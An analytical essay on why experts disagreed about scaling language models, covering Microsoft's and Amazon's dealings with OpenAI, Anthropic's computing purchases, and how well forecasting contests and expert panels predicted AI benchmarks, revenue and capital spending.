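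Microsoft and OpenAI built a supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. According to GeekWire, Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, so giving one to OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing from Microsoft's own AI teams. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest up to $10 billion more, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in 1981, and Microsoft later became the more valuable company.

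A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, the investment would break even at a 14 per cent chance of success, leaving out income from cloud services and the cost of waiting for the return. Microsoft's executives therefore did not need to think success was likely to justify even an investment this large.

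### Amazon's earlier opportunity

Amazon worked with OpenAI before Microsoft did. OpenAI listed Amazon's cloud division among its donors when it announced its founding in December 2015, and Nadella asked his team that day whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, on a contract that came up for renewal in September 2016. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return, and that its technology wasn't very good.

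This account comes from a departing customer, but nothing in it suggests that Amazon was trying to protect an existing product from AI. OpenAI's research did not threaten Amazon's shops or its cloud business, and a successful OpenAI would have bought a great deal of computing. The replacement effect can't explain why Amazon let OpenAI go. Amazon probably saw OpenAI as an ordinary cloud customer that wanted an unusually large discount. That was a reasonable view in 2016, when OpenAI had no language model to show.

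### What the proponents had to sell

Proponents of scaling also had an incentive to sound confident, because they needed other people's money to pay for computing. Altman made his claim about the history of AI while asking for $300 million of computing, and Musk's talk of imminent breakthroughs reached Microsoft during the same negotiations.

OpenAI's commercial motives became more explicit as its bills grew. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's products and partnerships, wrote in 2022 that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told staff they had to reach it to secure Microsoft's next investment.

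A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, and confident talk didn't do much to persuade well-informed investors. In 2018, Scott and Shum dismissed the claims they heard about AGI. Scott changed his mind after seeing language models that his own company had trouble copying.

In the February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers were well worth having, but that "they play a less important role". These statements would have made a poor case for funding scaling, so his belief in it evidently did not begin as a way of raising money.

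OpenAI needed much less money in 2016 than it did later, and its faith in scale grew along with that need. A cynic could argue that the need for money encouraged the belief, but a sincere belief would also explain the pattern, since OpenAI had to raise so much money because its leaders had decided to spend it on computing.

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. De Freitas and Shazeer left secure jobs at Google even though its chief executive asked them to stay, which suggests that they meant what they had been telling colleagues about chatbots. But they also founded a company that would make them rich if they were right. In an example like Arrow's, a start-up needs only a 5 per cent chance of success to justify its bet. The founders may need even less, because their investors bear much of the loss if the company fails. Staking a start-up on scaling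 therefore shows that its founders took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that they thought scaling would probably work.

### Anthropic's computing purchases

By 2026 Anthropic had more to lose, which made it a harder test. In an interview that February, Amodei told Patel his hunch was that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist in 2026 or 2027, and he was 90 per cent confident of one within ten years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying far more computing, and said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth for a real country of geniuses. Amodei replied that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest companies were buying, but acknowledged that it was spending somewhat less than some of them.

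His explanation was about timing. A company has to reserve computing power a year or two before it can use it, so it must guess its future income. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year and was running at around $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If growth continued at that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, enough to pay for $1 trillion a year of computing. The table applies Amodei's figures to an order of that size and to one of $300 billion a year, which he mentioned as an alternative:

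| What happens to revenue | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall on an order of $1 trillion a year | Shortfall on an order of $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
| Grows tenfold a year, but starts a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |

Even fivefold growth would ruin a company that had planned for tenfold growth. Amodei said that revenue of $800 billion would not save Anthropic if it had ordered $1 trillion of computing, and that there was no way to hedge the risk. He therefore accepted that Anthropic might sometimes have too little computing to serve all its customers.

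He was also much less sure about revenue than about what the models would be able to do. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as expecting the country of geniuses in one to two years, but he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years later. An AI system might discover a cure quickly, for example, but someone would still have to test the drug, manufacture it and get it approved.

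Amodei had other reasons for restraint. A model's performance improves roughly with the logarithm of the computing put into it, so each extra dollar buys less improvement than the one before. The industry's supply of computing was also limited. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that this figure was roughly tripling each year. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the 300 gigawatts he projected for 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He argued that the industry was therefore building about as much as his forecast required, though no company could safely order that much by itself.

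Anthropic's restraint is mostly evidence of prudence. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a forecast still has good reason not to stake a company's survival on it. A company that took that risk five years in a row, with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right each time, would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. Amodei's 90 per cent forecast also covered ten years, while the purchases depended on what would happen in about two. So his decision shows doubt about the date, and especially about the revenue, but he stated that doubt openly.

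Patel objected that Anthropic's behaviour was equally compatible with the view that AI was ten years away from earning trillions. Amodei rejected that view, saying he found it hard to imagine that the revenue would not arrive before 2030. But Patel was right that the purchases can't distinguish between the two views, because a careful company would avoid a ruinous order under either. Amodei's explanation was also likely to reassure investors, who want to hear that a company expects enormous growth and will survive if it comes late.

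The purchases are evidence against the suspicion that his confidence was only for show. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would spend $50 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in the United States, about five times its yearly revenue at the start of 2026. A company whose leaders privately expected language models to stop improving would have had little reason to commit that much.

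## Luck, hindsight and the record of forecasts

Amodei and his colleagues may have believed in scaling sincerely, and spent money accordingly, and still have been right mostly by luck. Many groups in the 2010s held strong views about how to build general intelligence, and people now remember the group whose approach worked. Suppose fifty groups each back a different idea, and each idea has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that one or more succeeds is

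1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Some group would therefore probably succeed even if no group had special insight. Its members could truthfully say they had been confident, but so could members of the groups that failed, who get interviewed less often.

Success would still be some evidence of insight. Suppose five of the fifty groups understood something the rest had missed, which gave each of the five a 20 per cent chance. Before anyone knew the results, a group picked at random had a 10 per cent chance of being one of the five. For a group that went on to succeed, the chance is

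(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

Anyone who assumed that every winner had insight would be wrong about almost half of them. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has counted the groups or knows what their chances were.

### The rival bets

Amodei reminded Patel that language models were only one of many things people were working on when he wrote his memo. Gwern looked back at some of the others in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Between them they mention:

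- robotics, which OpenAI worked on;
- large-scale reinforcement learning, in OpenAI's Dota 2 programs and in DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which played Go and the strategy game StarCraft;
- reasoning systems that researchers built separately from language models;
- automated searches for better network designs;
- single models trained on several kinds of data at once, such as text and images.

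The game-playing programs were very good at games but did not become general assistants. Gwern was once interested in automated design searches, but now thinks they wasted computing power compared with enlarging a standard model. Gwern thinks the models that combined several kinds of data were a good idea, but researchers didn't have enough data or computing power to make them work.

OpenAI was working on robots and games as well as language models. A laboratory that tries several approaches and moves its resources to the best one doesn't need to know in advance which one that will be, so OpenAI's success may be partly due to its range of projects. Amodei could reply that all these projects relied on the same idea, since his memo applied to robots and games too. But that idea produced results much sooner in some fields than in others, and he told Patel he wasn't sure he would have predicted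 the turn towards coding.

### How people remembered GPT-3

According to Gwern, the dismissive reception of GPT-3 did not last. Half a year later, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". By 2022, people thought the idea that bigger models worked better was too obvious to deserve credit.

Gwern was a partisan and named none of these researchers. But the description fits hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how strongly they had expected it. Proponents of scaling are just as prone to it, and Amodei's recollection of even odds in 2019 came seven years later.

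Gwern also published predictions in May 2022 for the next two years and later added notes on how they turned out. According to the notes, the worst miss was the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The release of ChatGPT soon led those companies to change their minds. Gwern judged another prediction, that neural networks would take over the analysis of data in tables, to be largely true. Nobody had yet confirmed a third, that the largest vision models would, without any special defences, resist images altered to fool them.

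These notes are more useful than most recollections, but Gwern attached few probabilities to the predictions, so nobody can score them properly. Gwern also wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be. If that is right, ChatGPT's success, which did the most to vindicate the proponents of scaling in public, was partly luck.

### Calibration and repeated scoring

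A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If they give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure of, about nine results in ten should fall inside. A common way to score a single forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe, so exaggeration doesn't help them.

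On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so Amodei's even odds could not have scored very well or very badly. A doubter who had given scaling a 5 per cent chance would have scored 0.0025 if it failed and 0.90 if it succeeded. One bad score is weak evidence that the doubter had poor judgement, because events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen.

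A series of forecasts is much more informative than a single one. Suppose Ann gives each of ten independent events a 50 per cent chance and Ben gives each a 10 per cent chance. If the first event happens, the evidence favours Ann by 5 to 1. If six of the ten happen, it favours her by about 1,500 to 1. This only works if both wrote their forecasts down beforehand, because otherwise they could reinterpret the questions or forget the failures. Scores on different AI tests also tend to rise together, so ten forecasts about AI are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

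### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group launched a contest to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for every score. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the platform paid forecasters according to how accurate their distributions were.

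The main benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
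| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The contest's forecasters had given very low probability to MATH and MMLU scores as high as the actual results. The best MATH score was 6.9 per cent when the contest began, and in one year it rose to roughly the level they had expected for 2025. But they slightly overestimated progress on altered images.

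The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended partly on luck. Google published the new record, set by its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, Steinhardt would have compared the forecast of 12.7 per cent with a record of about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But forecasters without that limit were surprised too. Steinhardt had paid a well-regarded group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI actually reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI progress, published a forecast for 2022 that missed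 by more than Hypermind's, and he afterwards called it "quite poor".

Steinhardt thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He himself found the forecasts surprisingly aggressive in 2021, and someone had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. His claim is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal because he had no written forecasts from ordinary researchers.

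One of Steinhardt's readers suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. On the Lambada benchmark, the best score went from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. The reader admitted that this advice came after the fact.

The next year's forecasts were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered predictions for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports the results. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, so both were well within the range he expected. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were slightly better than his, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

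Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had correctly expected gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger models, but when predicting MATH scores he had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data. He concluded that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have an incentive to be right than when they talk informally. Minerva's results probably also helped the experts, because they had just shown how large a jump could be.

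### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, or superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of short-term predictions. They made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Participants had given these chances to what AI went on to achieve:

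| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes were closely related, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate failures. But even if the four could only happen together, the superforecasters' forecasts implied at most a 2.3 per cent chance that they would.

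Results on climate technology make it harder to credit the AI specialists with special insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. The climate specialists were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work on a technology may simply be optimistic about it, and some will look accurate because their technology happens to do well.

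Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

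The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-run risks to humanity. Predicting MMLU scores well was therefore little extra reason to trust someone's forecasts for the rest of the century.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the early forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's uncertainty.

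The panel has so far tended to underestimate benchmark scores. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on the problems from one calendar quarter. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* called the forecast a substantial underestimate.

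A reader of that article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the median forecast amounted to about two correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so the abilities were less new than the scores suggested. The forecast was still wrong, but on such a small test each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

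In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted gain had occurred with more than seven months of the year left. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives the panel's dates for AGI, using a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

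The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047, although superforecasters had expected less of AI in the 2022 tournament.

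The institute also repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts now put a 35 per cent chance on AI reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040.

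### Objections to the panel's questions

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest description of the world. The blogger titotal shows why the answers can differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose that scenario if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. Averaged over both outcomes, the respondent should expect more than a third of the panel to choose it.

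At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted having misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 per cent means. The institute corrected its report after the criticism. It defended asking about the panel's future votes, arguing that researchers can score those forecasts in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason, but it would also have been useful to ask respondents directly for their own views. The AGI question is also about what the panel will agree on, so a sceptic who expects colleagues to be easily impressed could give an early date.

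*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario offered in the survey would be close to AGI. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Experts who expected much less progress had no matching scenario to choose, and the list may have made the slowest scenario seem like the least anyone could reasonably expect.

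Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of another round made the superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI's own forecasting ability. These criticisms apply to particular questions and summaries and don't affect the comparisons with LiveCodeBench and METR, which used numbers that anyone could check.

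### Where proponents expected too much

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed set of predictions by people who expect very fast progress. It describes a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months.

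The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but it did so in October. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5 per cent.

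The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged its categories, whereas counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The project considers this a worse indicator because nearly half the predictions were about computing power.

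AI 2027 deserves credit for predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, though its own team graded them. A scenario is also not quite the same as a forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timing had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had chosen detail over vagueness even where a particular detail was unlikely. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

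Kokotajlo gained his reputation with "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right. It did contain errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. Getting many detailed predictions right five years ahead deserves attention. But readers picked this post out of many after they knew what had happened, so it is weaker evidence of skill than the same record from a forecaster they had picked in advance.

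In March 2025 Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded it "False in the relevant sense", because the number of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but he gave no measurements. He agreed that the share of lines written was a very weak criterion. A model might write 90 per cent of the lines while people still did much of the planning, testing and system setup.

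His defence narrows the claim. Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, and in that sense the forecast was wrong. The narrower claim may have been right, but a chief executive can do a lot to make it come true within his own company. The case shows why forecasters need to say, before the deadline, where a forecast applies and how it will be measured.

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were wrong, including one that came close. Nine of the ten overestimated AI. Musk, for example, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and in 2025 he said that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026. Taylor cautions that people who publish striking short-term predictions are likely to be unusually optimistic about AI. The list therefore can't show how accurate proponents'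 predictions are on average.

Anthropic expects AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a larger claim that is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines this prediction in testable terms and gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, so its doubts show that people who take the prospect of powerful AI very seriously can still find a company's timetable implausible.

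### Dated predictions by doubters

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, wrote the only prediction that Taylor graded as fully correct. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks.

Marcus stated a testable limit and was right where many enthusiasts were wrong. But a single success can't show whether either he or Amodei is well calibrated. Predictions that nothing dramatic will happen within a few months are also usually right, as the tournament's no-change rule showed. A better test would be a long series of predictions in which doubters also said what progress they did expect.

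In 2023 Taylor set a small word puzzle and predicted that by 2025 AI might solve that exact puzzle but would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction as false and said she had underestimated language models, especially the ones that reason.

Most other forecasts by doubters can't be checked yet. Marcus said that in 2026 domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product". Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", expects language models to remain at the leading edge of AI for no more than another decade. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks AI able to do any intellectual task is decades away. Bold near-term forecasts can be proved wrong within a year or two, whereas a doubter who expects little before 2040 can't be proved wrong for a long time. A count of failed predictions therefore makes proponents look worse than doubters, even if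 both are equally bad at forecasting.

Older records suggest that forecasters may not always underestimate AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analyses these questions and also cites a 2021 study of 64 other resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Together with Steinhardt's first contest, this suggests that the rapid gains of 2022 surprised many people after a period in which cautious forecasts had been fairly accurate.

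### Benchmarks and economic effects

A survey by AI Digest shows how far forecasts of test scores and forecasts of economic effects can diverge. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results, of which these are the main ones:

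| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

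These forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, though some had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. They badly underestimated revenue, but not because they were sceptical about AI. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, since the companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, whereas it grew almost fivefold.

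Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also underestimated revenue. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been "much too bearish" about it, but somewhat too bullish about benchmarks. In 2026 she instead underestimated AI's abilities. Her forecast for time horizons was too low, and she predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by the summer she thought this prediction had already failed, though she found the case less clear when she looked into it.

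High revenue shows that customers want a product, but not how much more work they get done with it. Enthusiasts have so far tended to overestimate productivity gains. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but they were judging their own work, and the tools had improved since the trial. The AI Futures Project thinks even a real doubling of coding speed would speed up AI research by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power.

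Predictions of rapid job losses have been less accurate. Taylor marked as false a claim that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey also expected public concern about technology to grow several times as much as pollsters found it did.

In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks did not show who was right about the longer run. The two groups could agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores meant. The researcher Matthew Barnett, for instance, expects events to look roughly like "AI 2027" until around 2029, but he does not expect annual economic growth in the United States to exceed 15 per cent, or the share of people in the labour force to halve, before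 2030.

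## Whether the disagreement narrowed as results came in

Each explanation for the original disagreement also implies how that disagreement should have changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT let anyone see what larger models could do.

| If the gap came mainly from | Then after 2022 |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Doubters should have come round and given the results as their reason |
| Different starting probabilities | Both sides should have moved the same way and stayed some distance apart |
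| Conformity | Opinions should have barely moved, or moved in blocks when respected colleagues changed theirs |
| Incentives | Companies should have changed course once a rival made money, whatever their researchers thought |

The first two predictions are easier to tell apart in odds than in percentages, because people with different starting points end up at similar percentages once they see enough of the same evidence. If two people interpret every result in the same way, each result multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. In the earlier example, the proponent starts at 20 per cent and the doubter at 1 per cent, so the proponent's odds stay about 25 times the doubter's, however many results arrive. If that ratio shrinks, something other than shared evidence has changed at least one person's estimate.

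### What the incumbents spent

Companies changed their behaviour more than anyone else. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $155 billion on capital expenditure, mainly buildings and equipment, in 2023, according to the second-quarter edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). By the end of October 2026 they were planning nearly five times as much for the year. In the third-quarter edition, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared their plans in January and October:

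| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the spending reported in filings by these four companies and Oracle, and found that it grew 72 per cent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and the companies don't publish the AI share. Amazon, for example, spent nearly $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which about $51 billion went to its cloud division, AWS. The totals also exclude two of the incumbents, Apple and Baidu.

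The timing fits the incentive explanation, since the steep growth began after ChatGPT showed that a rival could attract a large number of users with a language model. Google's experience also matches Arrow's argument about replacement. Its managers acknowledged in October 2026 that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Rivals were already selling chatbots, so holding back would not have protected Google's income from search advertising.

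Incentives don't explain everything, though. DeepMind and Google Brain had started building very large language models by the spring of 2022, before any rival had earned much from one. Their researchers seem to have been responding to GPT-3's results. Very large spending followed only when there was a product to compete with.

The companies have also kept spending when shareholders would have preferred restraint, which suggests that their managers were not concerned only with the short-term share price. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated. It was Meta's first such quarter since it went public in 2012. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results, but Amazon and Alphabet still said they would spend considerably more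 in 2027.

The spending doesn't show that the managers now accept the scaling hypothesis. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and justified the spending by expected demand, saying that AWS could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter. The incumbents are now doing what proponents of scaling wanted, but perhaps for different reasons, since a company that doesn't believe in AGI can still make money by renting out computers to people who do.

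### What researchers said in 2025

Academic opinion moved much less, as far as surveys can measure it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Its panel surveyed 475 AI researchers, according to Smith (2025). About 76 per cent thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The sample was 67 per cent academic and 19 per cent corporate, according to van der Weij's post on the forum LessWrong.

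The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 17 per cent accepted the strong claim about scaling, had different respondents and a different question from the 2025 survey, so comparing the two can't show how much three years of results changed researchers' views. The 2022 statement concerned important problems in language processing, while the 2025 question concerned AGI, a much more demanding target. A researcher could have decided in between that scaling would solve most language problems and still have given the pessimistic answer in 2025.

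The meaning of "current approaches" had also changed. In 2022 the phrase would have suggested a larger GPT-3. By early 2025 it included reasoning models, and the survey question covered all of AI, not only language models. Each new method that works becomes a current approach, so the same share of researchers can keep saying that current approaches are not enough even as those approaches become more capable. The survey is also dated, since respondents answered before the release of GPT-5 or any of the models that METR measured in 2026.

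Respondents' values may have influenced some of their answers. Van der Weij reports that 77 per cent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred to pursue AGI directly. People who dislike the goal of AGI may be more inclined to doubt that scaling will achieve it, though that doesn't mean the 76 per cent who doubted it were wrong.

Repeating a question gives better evidence of changing opinions than comparing two unrelated surveys. In the evidence covered here, only the Forecasting Research Institute did this, asking its expert panel in both 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely importance by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings, and the difference between their averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. These changes over one year are small, but they are in the direction that the first two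 explanations predict. The panel's conditional median dates for the arrival of AGI were still around the middle of the century.

### People who changed their minds

Several well-known people changed their minds in public. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in The Economist in June 2022 that GPT-3 was hollow beneath a flashy surface. About a year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing, because newer models could do things he had thought machines would not do for a very long time. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

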